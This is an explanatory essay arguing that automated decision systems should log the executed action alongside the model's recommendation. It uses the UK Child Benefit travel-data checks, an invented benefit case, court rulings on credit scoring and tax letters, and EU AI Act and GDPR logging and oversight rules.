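# Logging the Action Taken, Not Only the Recommendation, in Automated Decision Systems

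## The steps between a model's output and its effect on a person

An automated decision system uses data about a person to help decide something about them, such as whether a bank grants a loan, whether a benefit continues, which patient a nurse sees first, or whether a post stays online. Its core is usually a statistical model or a set of programmed rules. More steps usually follow the model's output. Further rules filter it, staff accept or reject it, and other software, which a different team or company may run, moves the money or takes down the post. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) uses the term "decision pipelines" for such chains of inputs, decisions and flow-on effects. Here, a decision pipeline is the chain of models, rules, people and software that leads from data about a case to an act.

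Organisations keep logs of these systems, which are dated entries that software or staff write as events occur, so that someone can later work out what happened. The log closest to the model is often the easiest to build because the model's developers control the software that writes it. This log can show what the model proposed, but later steps determine whether the proposal reached the person and in what form. Conversely, an organisation that keeps records only of its final payments cannot find out whether its model was any good.

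### Recommendation, decision, executed action and effect

Four points in the pipeline need separate names. The *recommendation* is what the model or rule engine proposed, including a score or a ranking, before anyone or anything acted on it. The *decision* is the choice that a person or rule with authority to settle the case makes, and it may differ from the recommendation. The *executed action* is what software or a person in fact carried out. A failure to act counts as one, whether deliberate or accidental. The *effect* is the resulting change for the person, such as money that does not arrive or a dose that the patient has taken. Some invented examples:

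| Setting | Recommendation | Decision | Executed action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Decline the application | An underwriter approves a smaller loan | The bank transfers the smaller sum | The applicant has part of the money |
| Hospital | Alert for high risk of sepsis | A doctor orders an antibiotic | A nurse gives the dose two hours later | The patient receives treatment late |
| Content moderation | Remove the post as harassment | A moderator leaves it up | An older filter removes it anyway | The author loses the audience |
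| AI agent (a model that operates other software) | Delete a folder | The user approves | The command fails halfway | Half the user's files are gone |

Research has tended to focus on the recommendation and its accuracy. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, argue that this leaves out most of what matters, since a risk score can change a person's outcome only by changing what somebody decides. They distinguish between the prediction, the assessment, the decision and the outcome. The assessment turns a score into a category. For example, a patient whose score exceeds a threshold is labeled "high risk", which triggers a page to a nurse. Both the score and the label are part of the recommendation as defined above.

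Their scheme goes directly from decision to outcome. That may be close enough for a study of whether risk scores change judges' rulings. In a payment system, the decision and the payment are separate events, often handled by separate software, and either can occur without the other. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) comes closer to this distinction. It calls for organisations to record what actually happens when a system is in use, because daily practice tends to drift from the written procedure, and to record the actions that give effect to a decision, such as starting a loan. The law can also treat a decision and its execution as separate, and deliberately put time between them. For one US federal benefit, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires the agency to send written notice of its intent to stop payment "prior to effectuation of the action",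 except where it has confirmation that the recipient has died. The notice must allow 60 days for an appeal.

### What can come between them

Checks on Child Benefit claims in the United Kingdom are a real example of a pipeline with many of the possible steps. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays this benefit, wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without saying so. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how the Home Office, the interior ministry, compared claimants' details with airline passenger data and told HMRC which of them seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more. A match was in effect a weak recommendation to question the claim, because passenger data include people who booked a flight and never took it, and HMRC knew that the data alone could not show where anyone lived.

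HMRC then applied business rules, which are fixed conditions that cover every case. It dropped matches where the claimant had died, no longer received the benefit or was already under enquiry. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff also searched payroll tax records for signs of a continuing job in the UK, and they removed 527 of 4,183 matches because they found such signs. When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. With the same match and the same circumstances, a claimant who had a steady UK job and a misleading travel record would therefore have kept her benefit in 2024 but lost it, at least for a time, in autumn 2025. She would have kept it again from March 2026, when the check returned to the start of the process.

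Some pipelines also include a reviewer, the person who reviews or approves a case before the action, whatever their job title. Such a pipeline has a human in the loop. An override occurs when the reviewer or a rule replaces, changes or blocks the recommendation. Staff are not reviewers merely because they work in the organisation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, treats an organisation as in the loop only where a person reviews each case, and as out of the loop where an automatic threshold or suspension applies to every output. HMRC told the auditors that its staff suspended payments by hand, which would put a person in the loop, but those staff acted without the payroll check and before the claimant had sent any evidence.

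Cases can also wait in a queue before anyone acts on them. HMRC received 40,537 matches for the 2025 rollout, removed 2,077 through its early checks and opened 23,794 enquiries. It deferred the remaining 14,700 or so once problems emerged. The same kind of recommendation therefore led to a suspended payment for one claimant and to no action that autumn for another further back in the queue. A time-out moves a case to the next step when a deadline passes without a reply. In the first rollout, claimants had one month to send evidence, and HMRC ended the benefit of those who did not respond. Under the revised process, HMRC suspends payment after the first missed month and gives the claimant a further month before it makes a final decision.

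Batch jobs, which process many cases together at a set time, add further delays. The Social Security Administration's *How to Pay the PPL* (1999), an instruction for US benefit staff, describes a cut-off around the 22nd of each month. One-time payments that staff enter after that day go out at the beginning of the following month. Paying sooner requires a manual payment outside the system. Suspensions can also be delayed. According to Kiplinger's *Social Security Check Late?*, when the agency cannot locate a recipient, it suspends payments from the first month that the payment cut-off allows. A decision can therefore take a week or more to affect a recipient's bank account, even when nobody has made a mistake.

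Another organisation may carry out the last step. Singh and colleagues give the example of an app provider that passes data to a payment processor, and observe that data usually can't be tracked once it crosses such a boundary, whether between two programs or two organisations. Cobbe and colleagues therefore advise buyers of outside services to secure the means to audit suppliers or compel them to hand over information. Government departments can also lose track of what happens in another department. In the 2025 rollout, the Home Office's matching covered absences over the previous five years, compared with 12 months in the pilot. HMRC had not planned this and, the National Audit Office reports, found out only after the rollout had begun.

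### One benefit case and three logs

An invented case makes the consequences for record-keeping easier to see. A woman receives a monthly benefit of 640 euros, due on the 5th.

- On 3 March a model recommends suspending the benefit.
- On 4 March a caseworker overrides the recommendation and asks her for a payslip instead. The benefit is to continue in the meantime.
- On 5 March the payment run, a batch job, reads an old status flag and withholds the money. The flag dates from a check of her bank details in February. Staff had finished that check before the model ran, but the payment software still held the old value.
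- On 12 March the agency pays the 640 euros, and the money reaches her account the same day.

The agency keeps a log in each of three systems, and no entry in one refers to an entry in another.

| Log | Entries | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation log | 3 March: suspend | She received nothing in March, because of the model |
| Decision log | 4 March: recommendation overridden, payslip requested, benefit continues | She received 640 euros on 5 March as usual |
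| Payment ledger | 5 March: 640 euros withheld. 12 March: 640 euros paid | She received the money seven days late, for an unknown reason |

An auditor with only the recommendation log would see that the model proposed suspension and conclude, correctly but only by coincidence, that no money came on 5 March. The payment run would have withheld the 640 euros even if the model had never processed her case. The auditor would blame the model for a hardship it did not cause, and the agency might retrain it, but the next stale flag would still stop the next payment. The recommendation log also does not record the money that arrived on 12 March.

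The decision log accurately records what the caseworker chose, but it is wrong as an account of what happened to the woman. If she telephones on 6 March, an official who looks up her case in the log will find a decision to continue her benefit, and may well assure her that the money is on its way.

Only the payment ledger records the seven-day delay. The ledger is the agency's system of record for payments, meaning the agency treats its entries as authoritative. That is justified here if the entries show when money moved and not merely when the payment was ordered. But the ledger contains nothing about the model, the caseworker or the flag, so someone who reads it alone cannot tell a technical fault from a deliberate suspension that the agency later reversed. It also does not show how the delay affected her life, such as whether she paid her rent on time. Annual totals hide the delay altogether,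 because twelve payments of 640 euros come to 7,680 euros whether or not one of them was late.

An auditor can be misled as badly by two logs as by one. From the recommendation log and the ledger, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model proposed a suspension, the payment stopped, and someone changed their mind a week later. The decision log and the ledger are more useful together because they contradict each other, so the auditor would know to look for a fault between 4 and 5 March. The auditor would have to look in the payment software to find the flag itself, since none of the three logs has an entry for it.

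A command sent to a machine can differ from the machine's actual state, as it did at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's Unit 2 reactor partially melted down on 28 March 1979, in what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear power plant. A relief valve had opened as intended when pressure rose, then failed to close when pressure fell. The indicator light in the control room showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve. The operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut and did not heed other indications, and reactor coolant escaped for more than two hours. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists the missing position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate proxy. The regulator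 later required plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, a requirement that remains in its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. Likewise, the caseworker's entry of 4 March is good evidence of an order but not evidence that the payment system carried it out.

HMRC's records had a related gap, on a much larger scale. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), reported that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the enquiries from the first rollout and confirmed roughly 14,400 of those claimants as eligible. He said it had reinstated their awards and backdated payments to give them their full entitlement. The letter gives the number of eligible and ineligible claimants month by month. But when the National Audit Office asked how long reinstatement had taken on average,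 HMRC could not calculate it because it had no data on the time taken. HMRC presumably has a record somewhere of every payment it made. The nearest published figures show when enquiries were completed, not when families received their money. HMRC had completed 76% of enquiries for eligible claimants by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December.

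## Why the executed action establishes the consequence

The benefit case above left three accurate logs that disagreed about what had happened to one woman. If the question is what happened to the person, the record of the executed action has the best claim to answer it. The argument is short:

1. A person's money, liberty, treatment or access changes only when someone or something acts, or fails to act.
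2. Between the recommendation and that point, people and software can change the recommendation, block it, delay it or carry it out twice.
3. Two people can therefore receive the same recommendation and meet with different consequences.
4. So nobody can work out from the recommendation alone which consequence a given person met with.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026), a technical report on AI agents, defines when a record can answer a yes-or-no question of fact. For a record E and a question D, there must be a procedure f such that f(E) gives the true answer to D in every case the question covers. If two cases have identical entries but different true answers, no such procedure exists, because f can give only one output for each input. In HMRC's Child Benefit checks, for example, the same travel match could lead to a suspended payment in autumn 2025 but not in 2024.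 Adding detail about the model or protecting the log against tampering would not help, because neither would record whether the payment was suspended.

Later steps alter the outcome much more often in some systems than in others. If one program calculates a score and refuses the application a millisecond later, little can intervene. Even in a system this direct, payment software that gets no reply to an order may resend it and pay twice on one recommendation. A recommendation log may therefore match the actions taken nearly always in one organisation and half the time in another, and an organisation can only find out how accurate its log is by comparing it with the executed actions.

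### A parallel in administrative law

Cobbe and colleagues make a similar demand, based on English administrative law, under which courts review the conduct of public bodies. The courts usually ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, appeared unbiased, and made the decision without delegating it, rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts could likewise review an automated process, for the most part, without an explanation of how the model works.

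This body of law treats a decision as a process that begins before the choice and continues into its effects, so the framework covers twelve steps, from defining the problem to disclosing records. The requirement to record "what actually occurs" belongs to the "use" step. The next step, "consequences", covers how the organisation tells the person about the decision, what quality checks it makes, which new workflows it starts and what further effects these have.

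The framework is meant to do more than establish one fact in one case, and it does not rank the executed action above the other eleven steps. It also warns against keeping everything, because too many records can make it hard for a reviewer to find what they need and can expose people's private information. But incomplete records can mislead reviewers about where a problem lies. An organisation that has to choose what to keep has good reason to include the executed action, because no other entry can replace it.

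### Scores that settle the matter

Some recommendations leave little for later steps to decide. If a bank refuses every applicant below a certain credit score, the score in effect decides those cases, and a record of the score may seem sufficient.

European data protection law supports this objection. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA gave her her score and described in broad terms how it calculates scores. It kept the factors and their weights secret, and added that its customers made the actual contractual decisions.

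Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The CJEU held that SCHUFA's calculation of a woman's credit score was itself such a decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the result. The regulation does not define "decision", and the judges thought the word broad enough to cover a calculated probability. The calculation was automatic, and it affected the woman significantly because, as the German court had found, banks refused consumer loans "in almost all cases" where the score was too low. The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the woman, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not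 have the details.

The judges thus classed a recommendation as a decision because of what lenders do next. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often lenders refuse, which nobody could have derived from SCHUFA's file of scores. Even a strong pattern does not show what happened to a particular applicant. If banks refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, someone who inferred from a log of scores that all 100 were refused would be wrong about three of them and could not tell which three.

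The Court of Justice reaffirmed its position in a later case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, although NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that a mobile phone company might count as the ultimate decision-maker there. National courts have since had to work out how to prove that a lender drew strongly on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split in Germany. Some regional courts made proof easy. The Leipzig court considered an abstract risk of decisive influence enough, and LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) set out a rebuttable presumption that a firm that pays for scores relies on them. The Bayreuth claimant also had evidence of specific loan refusals, and the court awarded €3,000 in damages.

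Higher regional courts have wanted proof of a particular decision. OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025) concerned a man who wanted SCHUFA to stop scoring him solely by automated means. In it, the court gave notice that it intended to dismiss the appeal. The judges noted that he had not named any contract he had failed to get because of a score. They also doubted that scores determine the outcome of most loan applications, since German law requires lenders to consider other circumstances, such as income and assets. In their view, a score that the agency never shares has no external effect.

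An Austrian case shows why a recommendation alone may not support a claim. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency to explain its scoring. The record showed that a mail-order company had looked up his score on 14 April 2019, and that a bad score could lead such a company to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. It did not show what the company had done with his order. A lower court found for him anyway, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, annulled that ruling in June 2026 because a mere possibility that someone had used the score was not enough. Without a finding about a concrete decision, it said, nobody could assess whether the score had influenced one.

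Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the matter on 21 October 2026 and set aside four rulings about SCHUFA. It sent the cases back to Dresden, n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depends decisively on the score. SCHUFA does not have to disclose more for now, but Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, says the judges strengthened consumers' position on matters of proof. Hubrig (2026), in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls the rulings a dangerous change of course.

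Claimants who can point to a refusal have a stronger case. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden found that SCHUFA had violated a consumer's right of access by failing to explain a score of 85.96%. A lender had rejected that consumer's loan application.

Credit agencies also need to know about executed actions. Datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's scores where customers use them for an automated decision, unless the complainant consents. Without that consent, KSV1870 must either stop scoring the complainant or know what its customers do with the scores.

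### Reviewers who follow the recommendation

A caseworker who sees "high risk" on a screen may refuse a claim she would otherwise have allowed. The model has then affected the claimant even though a person made the decision. A record without the recommendation would omit part of the cause, which is a good reason to keep recommendations. But the recommendation affects the claimant only through what the caseworker does, and she may decide not to follow it.

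It can be hard to tell from records whether a score influenced a decision. The judges at OLG München asked whether the person deciding still exercises a choice or considers anything besides the score. Along with the score, SCHUFA passes on the basis of its calculation, which for the Munich claimant included past payment problems that he did not dispute. A lender might well refuse him because of those problems alone. The records would show a low score followed by a refusal whether the lender relied on the score or on the payment problems.

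Agreement between model and reviewer is therefore weak evidence of influence. Cobbe and colleagues advise organisations to record what information users saw and how the system presented it. These records at least make it possible to rule out influence, since a score that never appeared on the caseworker's screen cannot have swayed her.

### Authorisation without execution

Another objection is that accountability belongs to whoever authorised an action, whether or not anyone carried it out. Courts sometimes treat a decision as made when it is authorised. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) recounts an earlier case, Semunigus, in which a member of the country's Refugee Review Tribunal signed a decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the registry. Later that day the applicant's adviser sent further submissions. Registry staff sealed the copies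 on 16 June, and the letter to the applicant was dated 18 June. The trial judge held that the tribunal had made its decision once the member had signed it and handed it over, so the submissions came too late.

Anyone who wants to know whether the tribunal should have considered those submissions needs the decision record, because a log containing only the letter of 18 June would mislead them. But the decision record cannot establish what happened to the person. If an official unlawfully orders the suspension of a claimant's payments and a software fault prevents it, the official has still done wrong, even though the claimant is paid.

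The log also needs to link each execution to its authorisation, because a manager can withdraw an authorisation, or let it expire, before software acts on it. Janssen uses this as an example of what a plain list of actions lacks. The list shows that an agent used some authority, but not whether that authority was still valid then and covered what the agent did.

### A letter without a decision

In the Pintarich case, the Australian Taxation Office took an action that, according to the court, nobody had decided on. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 he owed the office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked it to cancel all the interest. An officer, Ian Celantano, spoke to Pintarich and noted on 5 December that Pintarich should pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission" of the interest.

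Celantano then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. Software generated a letter, which went out from another location on 8 December before he had read it. It offered to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including an estimated interest charge, by 30 January 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on the last permitted day. In May 2016 the tax office agreed to cancel only a very minor part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already cancelled it.

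All three appeal judges agreed that Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter, which was that he would owe nothing more on the account if he paid this sum. But two of them held that the office had made no decision about the interest. Following Semunigus, they reasoned that a decision generally requires both a conclusion that someone reaches through a mental process and an outward act that makes it final. Celantano had reached no conclusion on the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen very often.

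Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that an authorised official who issues what looks like a decision cannot later disown it by saying he meant something else. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automate, and noted that the bank had relied on the letter too. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018). The Tax Institute's commentator found the debate about what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but practically no help in running a modern tax system.

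The case supports recording executed actions, but it also shows that the record needs to include their content. Celantano's note recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. The note does not explain why he paid $839,115.43 when the tax was about $821,000, or why he and his bank believed that this sum would clear the whole debt. The letter explains both, but only if someone has kept its text. An entry such as "payment letter issued" would have been accurate but nearly useless, because Celantano said there were hundreds of templates and the court had no evidence of which one he had chosen.

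But the letter did not cancel the interest Pintarich owed, because two of three judges found that no valid decision lay behind it. An act that appears to change a person's legal position, such as a debt or a permit, can fail to do so for this reason. The premise that people's circumstances change only through action or inaction is therefore incomplete for legal positions. A record of the executed action can establish what Pintarich received and what he then paid, but whether he still owed the interest also depended on the decision.

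The two legal traditions also disagree about what a decision is. The CJEU held that a number calculated by a computer, without anyone's deliberation, was a decision, while the Australian majority held that a letter was not one, even though a taxpayer and a bank had both relied on it. Both may be right, since the judges were interpreting different laws with different purposes. But a log field named "decision" could use either definition. An entry recording that a letter with a certain text left the office on 8 December is correct under both.

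### Inaction and undelivered letters

When an employer leaves an applicant off the shortlist, no transaction takes place, so software that logs one entry per action records nothing, even though the applicant has lost a chance at the job. To record the omission, the employer needs the names of everyone considered, the names of those who went forward, and the date the selection closed.

*Pintarich* discusses a case with this structure. Two organisations applied to the Shire of Broome, a local authority in Western Australia, to hold polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The shire granted one permit. A state appeal court held that the shire had thereby refused the other application, even though no one had explicitly considered a refusal. A register of permits would contain only the grant, so a reader would have to compare it with the two applications to find the refusal.

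A missing entry proves little unless the log is otherwise complete, since the software may have failed to write one. Before the closing date, the case may also still be waiting, as HMRC's deferred matches were. Some omissions are also hard to notice. OLG München remarks that a bad score will hardly ever make a mail-order company refuse a sale; the company will at most insist on payment in advance, and customers have no right to buy on account. A customer who never sees an option to pay later may not know that anyone has turned her down. Whether she has lost anything significant is a legal and moral judgement, but it is easier to make if the company has recorded which payment options it offered her.

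Even a completed action may not have the intended effect. A letter can go to an old address, and a patient can spit out a tablet. An organisation should record the effect where it can observe it, but often it can't. The executed action is usually the last event that the organisation controls and can record in every case. How much it establishes depends on how reliably the effect follows. There is little doubt that money arrived if the recipient's bank has confirmed the transfer, but considerable doubt that anyone read a letter if the only record is a note that it went to the post room.

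### What the executed action does not explain

Establishing the consequence requires evidence of the executed action, but that evidence need not come from the organisation that acted. A bank statement or refusal letter may do just as well. If the organisation keeps no record, or does not share it, the person affected has to find the evidence, and the claimants in Munich and Austria had trouble doing so.

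The same evidence does little to establish why the action happened or who was responsible. Janssen considers a bare log that lists what an AI agent did, when, and whether the rules permitted it. Such a log cannot show whether a person could have intervened, because that depends on whether anyone had the power to stop the agent and enough time to use it. It also cannot show whether protected data left a controlled environment if it records that the agent sent something but not what kind of data it was or where the boundary lay. Janssen concludes that a record must also classify events in legally relevant terms and show how they relate to each other. This conclusion follows from the definitions, but Janssen's prediction that organisations with only bare logs will systematically fail to answer such questions needs an experimental test. Janssen describes a planned test with three expert panels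 but has no results yet.

A payment ledger is a bare log in this sense, so the one in the benefit case did not show why the 640 euros were withheld. To assign responsibility or correct the fault, an investigator also needs records of the recommendation, the decision and the state of the payment software, linked to show which of them led to the withheld payment.

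## What laws and standards require to be recorded

An investigator's chance of finding the records behind the withheld 640 euros depends partly on what the law required the agency to keep. Most European, British and US rules cover only one or two steps of the pipeline. The EU's AI Act requires a log of what the system did, US credit law requires a notice of what the lender decided, and data protection law gives organisations reason to prove that a reviewer had real influence. None of these rules requires a linked record from the model's output to the payment.

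### Logging under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or assessing eligibility for public benefits. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The duties differ between the *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A benefits agency that buys a fraud model is a deployer.

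The European Commission's *Article 12* requires providers to build high-risk systems that "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout the system's lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, events the provider needs to monitor the system after sale, and events the deployer needs to monitor it in use. This general duty does not mention the decision or the executed action.

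A lawyer might still read Article 12 as covering the executed action, since a wrongly withheld payment is surely relevant to identifying a risk. But the article concerns what the AI system can record, and in the benefit case an ordinary batch job withheld the money. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat several AI systems as one where their joint outputs influence an individual decision, according to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026). That might extend the duty to a second model, but hardly to a payment ledger. A provider could therefore probably comply with a log that ends at the recommendation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) makes a related complaint, that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim, such as a firm's assurance that a person approves every external email.

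In recruitment, such a log might stop at the AI system's ranking of applicants. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank on a pipeline in which software extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores each applicant against the job description and ranks them into a shortlist. Human resources staff make the final decision. The AI system's log could contain a rejected applicant's score and rank, but it would not show whether a recruiter opened her application unless the employer's own software supplied that entry.

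Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs to record a human step only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But the log need not show what the deployer then did, such as whether security staff turned the person away.

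Article 14 also sets the general rule on human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), interpret the output, override it and stop the system. These are abilities, so a working override button partly provides them even if nobody logs who presses it.

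Janssen nonetheless regards Article 14 as a better reason than Article 12 for keeping fuller records. A minimal log may satisfy part of the logging duty, but it does not show that oversight is effective. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when the useful evidence is the reviewer's name and authority, the event that should trigger an intervention and the route for escalating a case.

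### Who keeps the logs

Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's in nearly the same words. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and both apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires of them.

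The condition about control matters when the provider runs the model on its own servers, because the provider may hold all the log entries, leaving the deployer none to keep. An agency in that position needs a contract that gives it a copy of the logs, or at least access to them, before the provider deletes them.

Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and tell people that they are subject to it. It does not require deployers to record each review. However, police who use biometric identification on existing footage to search for a suspect must document each use in the case file and report annually on their use. They must also get authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, unless they are using the system to first identify a suspect based on objective facts.

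### Explaining a decision under Article 86

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the deployer took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

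To explain a decision under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a deployer needs a record of the system's output and a record of how that output was used. If an employer rejects a job applicant, her score and rank would help explain the system's role, but the employer also has to know whether the recruiter followed the ranking or rejected her for a reason of his own. A file with only the rejection would not show what part the system played. Unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made using the system's output.

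If the woman in the benefit case asked why no money came on 5 March, the agency would first have to work out whether Article 86 applies, since a stale flag, not the model, stopped the payment. Even if it does, the agency would have to explain the "decision taken", and it could truthfully describe the caseworker's decision to continue the benefit without mentioning the seven days she went without money. The right to an explanation therefore gives organisations a reason to keep records of the recommendation and the decision, but only an indirect reason to keep records of the executed action.

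The article also sets no deadline for asking, so someone who learns about the system's role after seven months can still ask, but the deployer may have lawfully deleted the log after six months.

### Which AI Act duties apply in December 2026

Article 12's logging duty and Articles 14, 19 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Legislators gave late technical standards and slow preparations in member states as reasons. The regulation left the wording of these four articles and of Article 86 unchanged.

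When a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore still use an unchanged 2026 scoring model in 2029 without having to meet the logging duty. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises organisations to allow for that date in procurement and contracts.

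Article 86 belongs to a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Its effect before December 2027 is less clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the postponed part includes the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. A deployer could also point to the exemption for systems already in service, which, read literally, limits the whole Act and not only the logging duty. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the high-risk uses, and that a right that starts in August 2026 should have some effect from then on. The wording allows both arguments, so a deployer would be unwise to assume that it can ignore a request.

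### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are meant to fill in details that the Act leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, sets out common logging capabilities and an information model (a shared scheme for describing events and their attributes). It went to national standards bodies as a draft in 2025. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging together with transparency and human oversight, so it could connect the system's log to the reviewer's work more directly than the Act does.

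According to Zhao's September 2026 survey, standards bodies are still drafting guidance on logging. The drafts Zhao examined have the same gap as Article 12. An agency could follow them closely and still be unable to show that it had paid someone on time.

A draft standard also has little legal force. Under the AI Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 and 26, and could use them to specify whether a log should include what happened after the recommendation.

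### When human review counts

Under data protection law, what a human reviewer did can determine which rules apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that are solely automated, so organisations have a reason to claim that a person was involved. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, someone who routinely applies an automated result without any influence on it does not count as human involvement. To count, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

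The GDPR does not require organisations to log every review. The guidelines advise recording the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it occurs, in the data protection impact assessment. That describes the process in general, as does the register of processing activities that Article 30 requires. But organisations must also be able to demonstrate that they comply with the GDPR. If a bank says an underwriter decided a case, it cannot use a general description to show that she looked at the applicant's file, or that she was free to depart from a score that the bank might otherwise rely on heavily, as in the SCHUFA case.

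According to Kowalski, the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act say that human involvement has no effect on whether an Annex III use is high-risk. A tool that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if a recruiter's careful review takes the final decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A provider can decide for itself that its system is exempt if the system performs only a limited task, such as preparing material for an assessment, and poses no significant risk. Kowalski also reported in August 2026 that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament.

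The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The Act allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, with tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about significant solely automated decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

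Had the test been in force in autumn 2025, it would not have been easy to apply to the payments that HMRC's temporary staff suspended by hand. A log entry with an official's name and the time of suspension would not show whether the official had given the decision any thought.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, goes further than the statute by advising organisations to record every decision an AI system makes, in guidance on AI and data protection that predates the 2025 Act. The record should include whether the person asked for human intervention, gave their views or contested the decision, and whether the organisation then changed it. This is closer to a case record, but a record of a changed decision does not prove that the organisation has paid the money or restored the account.

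In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. To show that its use falls outside the rules, a business would need evidence of all three.

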